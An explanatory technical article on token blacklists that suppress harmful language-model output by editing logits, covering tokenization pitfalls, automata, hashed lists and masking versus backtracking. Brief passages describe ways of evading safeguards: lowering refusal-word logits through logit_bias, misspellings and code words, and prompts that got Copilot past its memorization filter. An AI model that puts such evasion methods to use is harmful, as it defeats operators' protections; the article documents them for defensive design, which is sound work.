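# Token blacklists: suppressing harmful language-model output at the logit level, and keeping the list current

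## How a language model chooses a token, and where a blacklist acts

A token blacklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns that a language model must not write, together with the rule that enforces the list while the model is writing. Software manuals also call it a blocklist, denylist or "bad words" list. The rule changes the scores the model uses to choose each new piece of text, so that a listed word is excluded before it can appear. A company that runs a chatbot might use a blacklist to keep slurs, private names or the name of a toxin out of its replies. The method takes little compute and needs no retraining, but it is crude because it matches strings without regard to meaning. The way a model generates text affects both how much harm a blacklist stops and how an operator can keep the list current as people invent new words and new kinds of misuse.

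### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character, and each has an ID number. A program called the tokenizer splits incoming text into tokens and joins the model's output back into readable text. A model's vocabulary is the set of all its tokens. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 still used in code examples, has 50,257. Common words tend to have their own token while rarer ones take several, which makes banning a word harder than banning a token.

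For every position in its reply, the model computes one raw score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, and on its own it means little; what counts is how far one token's logit lies above another's. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes all the values positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the first token is about 2.7 times as probable as the second.

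The software then samples, drawing one token at random according to those probabilities. Operators can adjust the draw. Temperature divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between them and makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. In the example on OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, a setting of 0.1 keeps only the tokens in the top 10% of the probability mass. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest logit, which engineers call greedy sampling.

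The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This produces a new set of logits, from which the software draws the next token. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token or the reply reaches a length limit. A reply of 300 tokens therefore involves 300 separate choices, and the blacklist can act at each one.

### The edit to the logits

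The blacklist sits inside this loop, after the model has computed the logits and before the software draws a token. Its effect on token i is a single addition:

z'_i = z_i + b_i

The value b_i is 0 for a token that is not on the list, negative for a token with a soft penalty, and minus infinity for a token with a hard ban. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, a hard ban gives the token a probability of exactly zero. The remaining steps are the same as before, with z' in place of z.

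Engineers call the code that makes such an edit a logits processor. *Logits Processors*, the design document for vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, describes how it works. The model returns a table of raw logits, with one row for each request on the server and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The processor changes only the rows of requests that have it switched on, then passes the table to the softmax. One server can therefore enforce a blacklist for one customer while answering another without it. Logits processors also have other uses. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, part of the manual for an open-source model library, describes one that stops a model from finishing too early by holding the end-of-text token's logit at minus infinity until the text reaches a minimum length.

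For example, a model might have a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a blacklist containing A. The exponentials of the logits are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 31.19, so A starts with a probability of 20.09 / 31.19, or about 0.64. A hard ban removes A's term, which reduces the sum to 11.11 and raises B's probability to 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. A soft penalty of 2 instead lowers A's logit from 3 to 1, the same as C's.

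| Token | Logit | Probability | With a hard ban on A | With a soft penalty of 2 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| C | 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The ban spreads A's share over the other tokens in proportion to what they already had, so B is still 2.7 times as likely as C. The replacement comes from the model's own next choices, and the calculation does nothing to make those better than the first. In a Hugging Face example, GPT-2 continues "In a word, the cake is a" with "bit of a mess". With "mess" on the list, it continues with "bit of a surprise". The words before "mess" stay the same because the ban doesn't affect the output until that word comes up. In an example from an OpenAI help page, a developer who bans "pot" from a sentence about what one needs to make soup may get "saucepan" instead. Naming the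 same object with another word is harmless in a recipe, but less so when the banned word names a poison.

The effect of a soft penalty depends on the other sampling settings. Under greedy sampling, a penalty of 0.5 on A has no effect, because A's 2.5 is still higher than B's 2, whereas a penalty of 2 means B is chosen every time. A low temperature magnifies the penalty if the software applies the penalty before the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the penalty of 2 cuts A's probability from 0.87 to 0.10. The chance that A appears at least once also grows with the length of the text. If ten positions in a reply each had the probabilities in the table's last column, A would appear at least once in roughly nine replies out of ten.

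A hard ban holds at any temperature, but it can change which other tokens pass the top-p cut. With top-p at 0.8, only A and B can be chosen before the ban. If the software bans A before applying the top-p cut, the candidates become B and C, and C, which the model could not have produced without the ban, is chosen about 27% of the time. When every request on the server uses greedy sampling, vLLM saves computation by skipping any processor whose author has declared that it never changes which token has the highest logit. A blacklist can change that token, so if a programmer makes the declaration by mistake, the ban silently stops working under those conditions.

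### The blacklist among other safeguards

Lists of forbidden words are much older than language models. Forum and chat-room software scanned posts as users submitted them and replaced listed words with asterisks or a euphemism, or rejected the post. Users learned to evade these filters with misspellings, stray symbols and lookalike letters, and the filters also mangled harmless words that contained a listed one.

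Those filters worked on existing text, and so do two common safeguards around today's models: prompt filters, which check the user's request, and output filters, which check the model's reply. A sample response in Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI reasoning models* contains separate results for each. The prompt results cover a custom blocklist, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and categories such as hate and self-harm. That blocklist has a similar name to the token blacklist described here, but it checks the text of the request and does not change any logits.

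A prompt filter checks only the request, and an innocent request can still produce a harmful reply. An output filter can check the whole reply and take each word's context into account, but it then withholds the reply or cuts it off. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the company's newer API, lists a content filter among the possible reasons for an incomplete reply. A logit-level blacklist lets the reply continue with a different word, but it must act on each token before the rest of the sentence has been generated.

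Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, the billions of learned numbers used to compute its logits. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. The model can then refuse a request phrased in words that nobody thought to list, but changing its behavior takes more training, and nobody can tell from the weights exactly which requests it will refuse. By contrast, an operator can read every entry in a blacklist, change one, and know which tokens the change removes. This transparency is the main reason to use a blacklist when methods that account for meaning better are available.

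### Who can apply a blacklist, and who can leave it out

A provider that runs a model on its own machines has the most control over a blacklist. It can add the list to every request, and a user who only sees a chat window cannot remove it. Serving software supports this, though the operator must usually switch it on. NVIDIA, whose NIM product packages models for companies to run, lets the operator load custom logits processors but labels the feature experimental, leaves it off by default, and warns that custom code can cause wrong outputs or crashes. A custom processor can control the output completely. NVIDIA's sample code, for example, sets the score of every token except one to minus infinity at each step, so the server answers any prompt with the same three words. SGLang, another serving engine, also requires the operator to enable custom processors with a flag when starting the server,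 according to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*.

The operator of a NIM server chooses a default processor, but NVIDIA also lets callers specify a different one in individual requests. An operator who wants the ban to apply to every caller would have to block that option.

Some providers let customers adjust logits themselves. In OpenAI's Chat Completions API, through which developers' programs send requests to a model, the setting is called logit_bias. The developer lists token IDs and gives each a number from −100 to 100, which the server adds to the token's logit before sampling. According to OpenAI, values between −1 and 1 should shift a token's likelihood, and −100 should amount to a ban. Strictly, −100 is a very large soft penalty. In the four-token example, it would leave A with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is zero for practical purposes.

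Whoever sends the request controls this setting. A developer can use it to protect an app's users from harmful output, but it doesn't protect OpenAI from the developer, who could just as easily use it to make the words that tend to begin refusals less likely.

Support for the setting is also patchy. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, listed logit_bias as unsupported for the o-series of 2024 and 2025, which are reasoning models that write hidden working before they answer. OpenAI now recommends its Responses API for new projects, and the request settings it documents for that API include moderation of inputs and outputs but no logit bias. GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, works with both interfaces, but OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) specifies that tool calling, which lets a model run searches or use other software, requires the Responses API. A developer whose agent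 needs tools therefore has no logit-bias setting to use.

It is less clear whether developers can use logit bias in plain chat. The migration steps in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* have developers remove their temperature and top-p settings when the model's reasoning is on, but do not mention logit bias. A developer would probably have to send a test request to find out. OpenAI itself can edit logits on its own servers, whatever its interfaces expose.

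Unlike a chat user, someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home has no blacklist to bypass, because the blacklist is part of the serving software and isn't distributed with the model. In vLLM, the logit-bias and bad-words settings are both empty by default. NVIDIA's *Source code for tensorrt_llm.sampling_params* shows that the same is true of the "bad" strings setting in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine. The effects of refusal training, by contrast, are stored in the weights, although further training can weaken them.

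A blacklist is likely to work better against accidental harm than against deliberate misuse. If a user asks for a joke and the model produces a slur that nobody wanted, the user has no reason to work around the list, so an entry that covers the slur's usual spellings will mostly be enough. Someone who wants the harmful text will react to the ban. They may ask for a misspelling, set up a code word, or switch to a model they can run themselves. A measured drop in slurs over ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence of how the same list would hold up against someone probing it.

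## Matching words and phrases against tokens

An operator writes a blacklist in words, but the software that enforces it can only change the scores of tokens, so it has to work out which tokens spell each word. There is usually more than one way to spell a word in tokens. Most tokenizers treat a space as part of the token that follows it, so "talk" in mid-sentence and "talk" directly after a quotation mark are different tokens. In Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, their IDs are 5063 and 33085. Capitalizing a word also changes its tokens. An operator who bans only the ID for "talk" without the space leaves the most common form of the word available.

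A model can also build a word out of smaller tokens. Clay's blog post *Using Finite State Machine (FSM) and Rollback Mechanism to Restrict LLM* lists 64 ways Gemma 2 could spell "listen", from a single token to six separate letters. Six letters can be split in 2⁵ = 32 ways, each with or without a leading space. A blacklist of three entries ("listen", "talk" and a two-word insult) expanded to 140 token sequences.

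Most of these spellings almost never appear in ordinary output. A tokenizer normally splits a string the same way every time, so the model learns to write words in the split it saw during training. But banning the usual split leaves the others available, and the model may then produce the same word from different tokens.

### Banning the first token or the last

The simplest rule for a word of several tokens is to ban its first token everywhere. The software needs only a list of token IDs and makes the same adjustment at every step. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing overused phrases from fiction, illustrates the drawback with "catatonic". If the tokenizer splits it into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks the word "cat" itself and every other word whose first token is "cat".

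OpenAI's logit_bias setting applies at every position, so it can't ban a token only in certain contexts. To block "catatonic", a developer who has only that setting could ban the word's last piece, "atonic", instead of "cat". This works when the last piece is rare, but not when it is as common as "ing".

In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) measured how much piecewise bans harm translations. They translated English sentences into Czech, then translated them again with a ban on every output word missing from the human reference translations. One version rejected any candidate translation containing any piece of a banned word, which is stricter than banning only the first piece. The other rejected a candidate only when all the pieces appeared in order. On a test set of 50 sentences, 3% of the banned words remained under the piecewise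 ban and 5% under the whole-word ban. The translations scored 0.476 and 0.577 respectively on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, against 0.599 with no ban. The piecewise ban therefore removed slightly more words but lowered the score several times as much. The words that survived both bans were probably capitalized forms or unusual splits, since the count ignored capitals.

Most serving software uses a rule closer to the whole-word version. It bans the last token of an entry only when the model has just written all the earlier ones. In vLLM, the *logits_process* code converts each entry into a list of token IDs when a request arrives. It puts one-token entries into a fixed table of hard bans. For a longer entry of n tokens, it checks before each new choice whether the last n − 1 tokens of the text match the first n − 1 tokens of the entry. If they do, it puts a hard ban on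 the entry's final token for that step. With "catatonic" on the list, the model can still write "cat", and the ban on "atonic" applies only directly after "cat".

This rule avoids blocking harmless words that share a beginning with a banned word, but it matches only the exact token sequence on the list. If the vocabulary also contains "at" and "onic", the model can still produce the banned word as "cat", "at", "onic". The rule also takes effect only after the model has written the start of the word, which it must then finish some other way.

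The list of sequences can have gaps too. vLLM encodes each entry with and without a leading space, but it keeps the version with the space only if it has a different first token and the same number of tokens as the version without. If a word takes one token after a space and two otherwise, the code bans the two-token form and drops the one-token form, which the model would normally use mid-sentence. The code doesn't generate capitalized forms, so an operator has to add those as separate entries. Anyone who relies on a setting like this should check the resulting token IDs as well as the words entered.

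### Banning by stem

Listing every form of a word by hand is tedious, particularly in languages with many inflections. A stem rule tries to cover them automatically. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) built one for the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which a player must describe a word without using certain related words. Their software finds each forbidden word's stem (roughly, the part that stays the same when the ending changes) and lemma (its dictionary form). It then bans every token in the vocabulary that begins with the stem or lemma, or that is itself the beginning of either. The same hard bans apply throughout the reply.

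Matching in both directions makes the rule hard to evade by splitting a word differently. However a word that starts with the stem is split, its first token is either a beginning of the stem or the stem followed by more letters, and the rule bans both. But it also bans many short fragments needed for unrelated words.

One card in the game forbade the phrase *per la miseria*, a mild exclamation. The software banned *per* ("for"), *la* ("the") and *miseria* as separate stems, which removed 2,171 tokens. These included common prepositions and articles, the Italian word *larghezza* ("width") and the English word "permitting". The rule removed an average of 469 tokens per card across 194 cards.

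That is under 0.2% of the model's vocabulary of 262,145 tokens, but the share of the vocabulary is a poor measure of the damage because a handful of function words make up a large part of any text. An operator could avoid this failure by leaving words like "the" out of the stemming step, but unrelated words can also share a short stem, as "permitting" shows.

Candussio and colleagues also tried a version that waits until the model has finished a word, stems that word, and compares the result with the forbidden stems. It bans no tokens in advance, so the model can still write *larghezza*, but the software must go back and rewrite whenever it finds a match.

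### Tracking the whole list at once

vLLM's implementation of the last-token rule checks every entry at every step. This is fine for a list of fifty entries but wasteful for one of fifty thousand, because most entries are irrelevant to the text at any given step and many begin the same way.

A trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token, removes the duplication because entries with the same beginning share branches until they diverge. Jon and colleagues used one for a soft-penalty version of their ban. Each node stored the IDs of the tokens that would complete an entry from that point, and the software penalized only those tokens.

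A finite automaton is a trie with extra links that tell the software where to go when a match breaks off. At any moment it is in one state, which records how much of an entry the most recent text has matched. Suppose a blacklist has two entries, "tick tick boom" and "tick tock", and every word is a single token. The model is writing a story about a clock:

| Text so far | Longest match with the start of an entry | Tokens banned at the next step |
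|---|---|---|
| The clock went | none | none |
| The clock went tick | tick | tock |
| The clock went tick tick | tick tick | boom, tock |
| The clock went tick tick tick | tick tick | boom, tock |
| The clock went tick tick tick and | none | none |

After one "tick", only "tock" would complete an entry. After two, "boom" would complete the longer entry, and "tock" stays banned because the second "tick" could also be the start of "tick tock". The third "tick" is neither "boom" nor "tock", so the automaton follows a failure link, which leads to the longest ending of the text that is also the beginning of some entry. That ending is still "tick tick", so the automaton stays where it is. When the model writes "and", no such ending exists and the automaton returns to the start.

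Leaving out the failure links is an easy mistake. Clay built a machine with 150 states from the 140 token sequences, and the printed code goes back to the start whenever a token doesn't fit, without checking whether that token begins another entry. In the phrase "everyone on the list talk", for example, the token "list" puts the machine partway through a possible "list" + "en", where it can advance only on "en" or "e". The next token, "talk", is neither, so the code resets and moves on, letting "talk" through even though it is on the blacklist.

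The standard automaton of this kind is Aho–Corasick. *Boundary-Free Contextual Biasing* (2026) uses it in speech recognition to make chosen words more likely, the same operation as a soft penalty with the sign reversed. The paper's example is 東京都, the Japanese name for the Tokyo metropolitan area, which contains both Tokyo (東京) and Kyoto (京都), overlapping by one character. A failure link lets the automaton find both in one pass. The work per step does not depend on how many words are on the list.

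That automaton reads characters, which also solves the problem of the 64 spellings. The letters of "listen" come in the same order however the model splits the word, so one six-letter path covers every spelling. The software still has to choose tokens, so it works out in advance where each token would lead from each state. If the text so far ends in "li", the token "sten" would complete the entry, so the software bans it. The token "st" would move the automaton on to "list", and "on" would send it back to the start. *Fast, High-Fidelity LLM Decoding with Regex Constraints*, on Hugging Face's blog, describes the same conversion from characters to tokens in Outlines, a library that makes a model's output follow a set format.

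*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) covers restricting a model to a list of permitted strings, but the same method of tracking state works for a blacklist. The set of allowed tokens depends only on the automaton's current state, so the software never has to reread the text. For a blacklist, that set is the whole vocabulary except the tokens that would complete an entry.

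If "cat" is on the blacklist, an automaton that reads characters and ignores word boundaries will also block "education", which contains it. Adding word boundaries to the entry helps, but then the software can't tell whether a word is complete until it reads what comes next.

### When one automaton becomes too large

For plain words and phrases, the automaton is a manageable size. A list of 10,000 entries averaging 12 characters needs at most about 120,000 states. The full table for converting it to tokens is much larger, because it has one cell for every combination of state and token, or about 31 billion cells with a vocabulary of 262,145 tokens. Software can reduce this by computing a state's row only when the text reaches that state, since most states are never reached.

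Patterns with gaps can require a much larger automaton. Suppose an operator wants to stop replies that mention a certain chemical and, anywhere later, a certain piece of equipment. For one such entry, the automaton only has to track whether the chemical has come up. For 20 entries with different pairs, it has to track which of the 20 chemicals have come up. A standard automaton can be in only one state at a time, so it needs a separate state for every combination, or 2²⁰, which is just over a million. Each additional entry doubles that number, so 30 entries need more than a billion states.

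NCO, a method that Jin and Han published in May 2026, avoids the combined automaton by matching patterns while the model is generating. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), a paper on filtering text as it streams to the user, traces this old idea to a construction by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. In its simplest form, the software keeps a small record of progress for each pattern and updates the records after every token. The 20 chemical-and-equipment entries need 20 small records instead of a million states. A new entry adds one more record, which also makes the list easier to change while the server is running.

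Saving memory this way takes more time, because the software does more work at each step, and that work grows with the number of patterns in progress. The software must also still find which of the 262,145 possible next tokens would complete a pattern, and testing them all would be slow. One way to avoid this is to choose a token first, test only that token, and choose again if it would complete a pattern.

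### Entries that describe a pattern

Some harmful strings, such as email addresses and credit card numbers, are too numerous to list, but their format can be described by a regular expression, a short formula for a class of strings. A US Social Security number, for instance, is three digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and four digits.

*Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, applies such formulas to logits. The software checks a rolling window of the model's latest text for the beginnings of email addresses, Social Security numbers, IP addresses and credit card numbers. When it finds one, it masks the tokens that would continue it. The usual alternative is to redact personal data from the finished text, but if the reply appears on screen word by word, the user may read the data before the filter catches it.

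The timing of the ban matters more for sensitive numbers than for words. Blocking "catatonic" at its last token is enough, because "cat" reveals nothing. But if the blacklist blocks only the last digit of a Social Security number, the output already contains the other eight, and the ninth has only ten possible values. The ban therefore has to start earlier, when the text might still turn into something else. Three digits and a hyphen, for example, could also be the start of a phone number or a part number. The earlier the mask starts, the more harmless numbers it blocks.

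The workshop paper reports tests of its method on a synthetic set of 14 kinds of personal data. Some prompts gave the model the true beginning of a secret, some rephrased the context, and some asked for data as a record. The paper reports a substantial reduction in leaks with competitive delays. It also describes the privacy guarantee as provable, which can only be true of strings in the formats that the patterns describe. A model can leak a number without matching any pattern by writing it in words or putting spaces where the pattern has hyphens. Names and medical histories have no fixed format for a pattern to describe.

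Regular expressions also create a security risk, because some of their features can make matching so slow that an attacker could overload a server. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* points out that this can happen even in matching engines designed to avoid the best-known cause. Its filter therefore accepts only a small set of pattern features, which seems a sensible restriction for any blacklist that several people can add to.

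### Hashed lists

Lists at the other extreme contain only exact strings, but too many to store in full. The best-documented example comes from research on privacy and copyright. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes MemFree decoding, a method meant to prevent this by using the training data itself as the blacklist.

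The entries are n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. Each time the model proposes a token, the software checks whether that token and the n − 1 before it form an n-gram that occurs in the training data. If so, it bans the token and draws another. It only needs to check the run that ends in the new token, because it has already checked the earlier ones. The check happens before top-k sampling narrows the candidates, so there are always k permitted tokens to sample from.

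A small n makes the blacklist block ordinary phrases, while a large n lets a model reproduce a fairly long passage before anything matches.

To save memory, Ippolito and colleagues stored the list in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an entry, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, it computes the string's positions the same way. If any bit there is 0, the string is definitely not on the list, so the software never misses an entry. If all are 1, the string is probably on the list, but other entries may have set those bits, so the software sometimes blocks a string that isn't listed.

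For a row of m bits, N entries and k hash functions, the rate of these false positives is roughly:

(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

A Bloom filter with ten bits per entry and seven hash functions has a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. At one lookup per token, it would wrongly block two or three tokens in a 300-token reply. Using 20 bits per entry and 14 hash functions lowers the rate to below 0.01%.

Ippolito and colleagues applied this to the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. A filter containing every 10-token run took up 40.5 gigabytes. They reasoned that models mostly memorize text that is repeated in their training data, and storing only the runs that occurred more than once reduced the filter to 1.6 gigabytes. They found no loss in the model's performance on other tasks.

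An operator could also store a long blacklist of names or addresses in a Bloom filter, so that the file would not contain the private data in readable form. But the operator would lose the main advantage of a blacklist, which is that people can read it to see what is on it. Entries are also hard to remove. Several entries may share a bit, so setting it back to 0 could delete others, and a basic Bloom filter has to be rebuilt from the original list instead.

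### Near-copies and other forms of the same word

MemFree kept every listed run of tokens out of the output, but the models still produced the memorized passages in slightly altered form. When the filter blocked the exact next token, the models produced a misspelling, a different punctuation mark, an extra space or "&" in place of "and", and then continued the passage. A single change breaks every n-gram that contains it, but a human reader would regard the result as the same text. The altered tokens were the next most likely ones, and nobody had asked the models to avoid the filter.

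People can also evade exact matching on purpose with little effort. Ippolito and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter that withheld suggestions when roughly 150 characters matched existing code. The filter checked output rather than editing logits, but it also matched exact strings. When they asked Copilot for a well-known function from the video game Quake, it stopped partway through. When they put a comment symbol at the start of each line of the prompt, it wrote the whole function as comments. When they gave the variables French names, it produced the function with French names.

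They also measured how much memorized text an exact-match test misses. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share, and treated anything above 0.75 as a copy. In the worst case, this test found twice as many memorized passages as exact matching did. They warned that the threshold is rough and may count too many passages or too few.

Exact matching most often misses a single banned word because the word appears in a different grammatical form. Jon and colleagues studied this in Czech, where nouns, verbs and adjectives change their endings constantly. They trained one model to avoid a list of banned words that it received along with the sentence to translate. In a standard news test, 9% of the banned words still appeared in exactly the banned form. The figure was 34% when the researchers reduced all the words to their dictionary forms before comparing, so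 about a quarter of the banned words had come back in another form. In one sentence, the model replaced the banned *tvrdil* ("claimed") with *tvrdí* ("claims"). In another, it switched between two accepted spellings of the word for "discussion".

Changes in how a word splits into tokens also caused failures. One Czech adjective on the list was normally two tokens. In the new translation, the model put a quotation mark before it, which changed the split, so the blacklist missed the word and it appeared in full.

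These results come from a model that had learned to follow the list, so the 9% is weak evidence about a hard ban on logits, which would have stopped any exact sequence of tokens on the list. The other 25% is more relevant, because a hard ban on *tvrdil* does not block *tvrdí* unless that form is also on the list or the two share a banned token. The problem should be smaller in English, which has fewer endings than Czech, but plural slurs still need to be blocked along with the singular forms.

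Jon and colleagues tried to fix this by training another model on stems instead of full words. The share of banned words that reappeared with a different ending fell from 25% to 17%. But the share that appeared in their original form rose from 9% to 22%, and the total in any form rose from 34% to 39%. The translations also matched the human references less well. For a ban at the logit level, it is safer to generate the inflected forms from a dictionary and add each one to the automaton. The automaton can hold thousands of extra strings with little overhead. This covers the forms in the dictionary, but not the misspellings that users invent to get past the list.

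## Banning, penalising and backtracking

When the next token would complete a blacklist entry, or an entry is already in the text, the software can ban the token and continue, penalise it so that it is less likely but still possible, or backtrack by deleting part of the text and letting the model try again. These methods produce noticeably different text, even with the same list and model.

### The ideal result

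A sensible standard for comparing them is the text the model would write if it simply never happened to use a banned string. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, define this as a probability distribution over complete texts:

P*(w) = P(w) / Z if w contains no banned string, and 0 otherwise

Here P(w) is the probability that the unrestricted model writes the text w, and Z is the total probability of all permitted texts. The ban raises the probability of every permitted text by the same factor, so if one permitted reply was twice as likely as another before the ban, it still is afterward.

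The standard measures how faithful the output is to the model, not how safe it is. A reply that conveys the same insult in unlisted words even becomes slightly more likely.

The simplest way to reach the ideal is rejection sampling, in which the software generates a whole reply, discards it if it contains a blacklist entry, and starts again. If each token has a probability p of causing a violation, a reply of d tokens takes about 1 / (1 − p)^d drafts on average. A 300-token reply takes about 1.35 drafts when p is 0.1%, and about 4.8 million when p is 5%.

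Starting again therefore adds little computation if ordinary replies rarely contain a banned word, though the text must be hidden from the user until it is finished. It is very unlikely to work when the prompt steers the model toward the banned words, as prompts from people seeking harmful text usually do.

### What masking produces

Masking, the token-by-token hard ban described earlier, keeps every listed string out, but it doesn't sample from the ideal distribution.

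Melcer and colleagues show this with a model that writes two tokens, each either A or B, and gives each of the four possible texts a probability of 1/4. With AA on the blacklist, the ideal is 1/3 each for AB, BA and BB. Under masking, the model still starts with A half the time, because A alone is permitted, and the mask then leaves B as the only second token. AB, the only other text that starts with A, therefore receives all of AA's probability and ends up at 1/2, while BA and BB stay at 1/4.

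The distortion is much worse when the permitted continuation was unlikely before masking. If B follows A only once in 10,000 times, AB should almost never appear, but masking still produces it half the time, about 5,000 times as often as the ideal.

The same thing happens in real text. Suppose "catatonic" is on the list and the model has written "The patient was cat", with a 98% probability that "atonic" comes next. The mask removes that token and multiplies the probability of every other token by 50. The model then has to continue from "cat" with one of the tokens that shared the remaining 2%, which could well produce a misspelling or a word that makes no sense there.

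*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) generalises this. It calls the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step the feasible mass. Masking divides by the feasible mass at every step, so a text's final probability is its original probability divided by the product of the feasible masses along the way. The ideal divides every text's probability by the same Z. For AB, the feasible masses are 1 and 1/2, so its probability doubles.

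For a blacklist of rare words, the feasible mass is close to 1 at nearly every step, so masking changes almost nothing except at the few steps where the model was about to complete a banned word. A required format, such as a database query, restricts nearly every token, and the effect can build up over the whole text.

In a longer toy example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rules permit 00000 and any string that starts with 1, so each of the 17 permitted strings should have a probability of 1/17. Masking lets the model start with 0 half the time and then forces four more zeros, so 00000 makes up half of the output.

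*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that applying masking to a model's final answer generally improves performance, because probability moves from invalid answers to valid ones. That makes sense when an invalid answer is useless, such as when a program has to read a form. But a banned word usually fits its sentence, so a blacklist can improve quality less and harm it more.

### Why the ideal is hard to compute

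There is an exact rule for producing the ideal distribution one token at a time. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives it from Bayes' rule:

P*(v | text) = P(v | text) × h(text + v) / h(text)

The function h is the probability that the model, writing freely from a given point, would finish without a violation. In the two-token example, h is 3/4 before the first token, 1/2 after A and 1 after B. The rule therefore lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/2 × (1/2) / (3/4) = 1/3. It does this before any violation has occurred, because text that starts with A has a 1/2 chance of ending in one. Masking only checks whether the next token is allowed, so it can't make this correction.

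Computing h is difficult because it involves every possible continuation. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that an exact calculation of this kind is #P-hard in general. It is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic formula, for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof builds a model that generates a random string of zeros and ones, treats it as true/false values for the variables in a logical formula, and ends the text there only if those values make the formula true. The probability of ending at that point equals the share of possible strings that are solutions, so computing it would also give the number of solutions. The proof uses a fixed text length as its condition, but the same construction works for a blacklist if the model generates a banned word whenever the formula is false.

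This is a worst case, and a chatbot's replies don't encode logic formulas. But it explains why practical methods either approximate h or discover it by trial and error.

### How far to go back

A trial-and-error method lets the model make a mistake, deletes some of the text and tries again. Melcer and colleagues point out that masking also fits this description, with only the offending token deleted. Methods that stay closer to the model's original probability distribution delete more text.

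ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts again from the first token whenever a draft contains a banned string. Before restarting, it rules out that draft and subtracts the draft's probability from every token that led to it. Ruling out AA takes 1/4 from the texts that begin with A, so after rescaling, the probability of A at the first token falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is the ideal value. ASAp works well when a few bad texts hold most of the bad probability, but it becomes very slow when there are many, because it has to generate each one before it can rule it out.

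Approximately Aligned Decoding (AprAD) is Melcer and colleagues' compromise. After a violation, it makes the same correction as ASAp but tries to keep most of the draft. It uses a test from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. Going through the draft from the start, AprAD compares each token's probability before and after the correction. If the probability has fallen, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old. At the first token it rejects, it draws a replacement and lets the model continue from there.

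In the example, the first A had a probability of 1/2 and now has 1/3, so the software keeps it two times out of three, and the second token then has to be B. Otherwise, the software replaces the first A with B and leaves the second token open. In a long text, one failed draft is a tiny part of everything that could follow the opening words, so the test nearly always keeps them, and the software usually returns to a recent point where the model had several plausible options.

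The Antislop sampler of Paech and colleagues goes back to the first token of the banned string and lowers that token's probability. With a hard ban on AA, it would return to the first A and block A there, even though A could also have led to AB. The table gives the resulting probabilities for the two-token example.

| Text | No ban | Masking | Antislop with a hard ban | AprAD | ASAp (same as the ideal) |
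|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Unlike masking, which makes near misses too common, Antislop makes them too rare. For a blacklist, too few is arguably better than too many, because a near miss is often a garbled version of the banned word.

Melcer and colleagues ran a larger simulation with three equally likely tokens and texts three tokens long. In one case, they banned every text beginning with A except AAC. Each of the 19 permitted texts should then appear equally often, but masking starts with A a third of the time and can then only produce AAC. They measured the distance from the ideal distribution with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.38 for masking, 0.15 for AprAD and 0.001 for ASAp. All three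 methods needed 1.1 to 1.2 model calls per token of output. When only two of the 27 texts were permitted, masking needed 1.8 calls per token, AprAD 2.7 and ASAp 5.7.

### Writing without a vowel

To see how this affects real prose, Melcer and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, write lipograms, which are texts that avoid a particular letter. They used five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, with one version of each task per vowel, for a total of 25 prompts. The model answered every prompt under four methods, with limits of 200 tokens and 2,000 model calls per answer.

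Four AI researchers then rated 25 answers each without knowing which method had produced them. They scored quality from 1 to 5, regardless of whether the answer obeyed the rule, and adherence to the rule's intent from 1 to 3. Any answer containing the forbidden letter automatically got a 1 for adherence.

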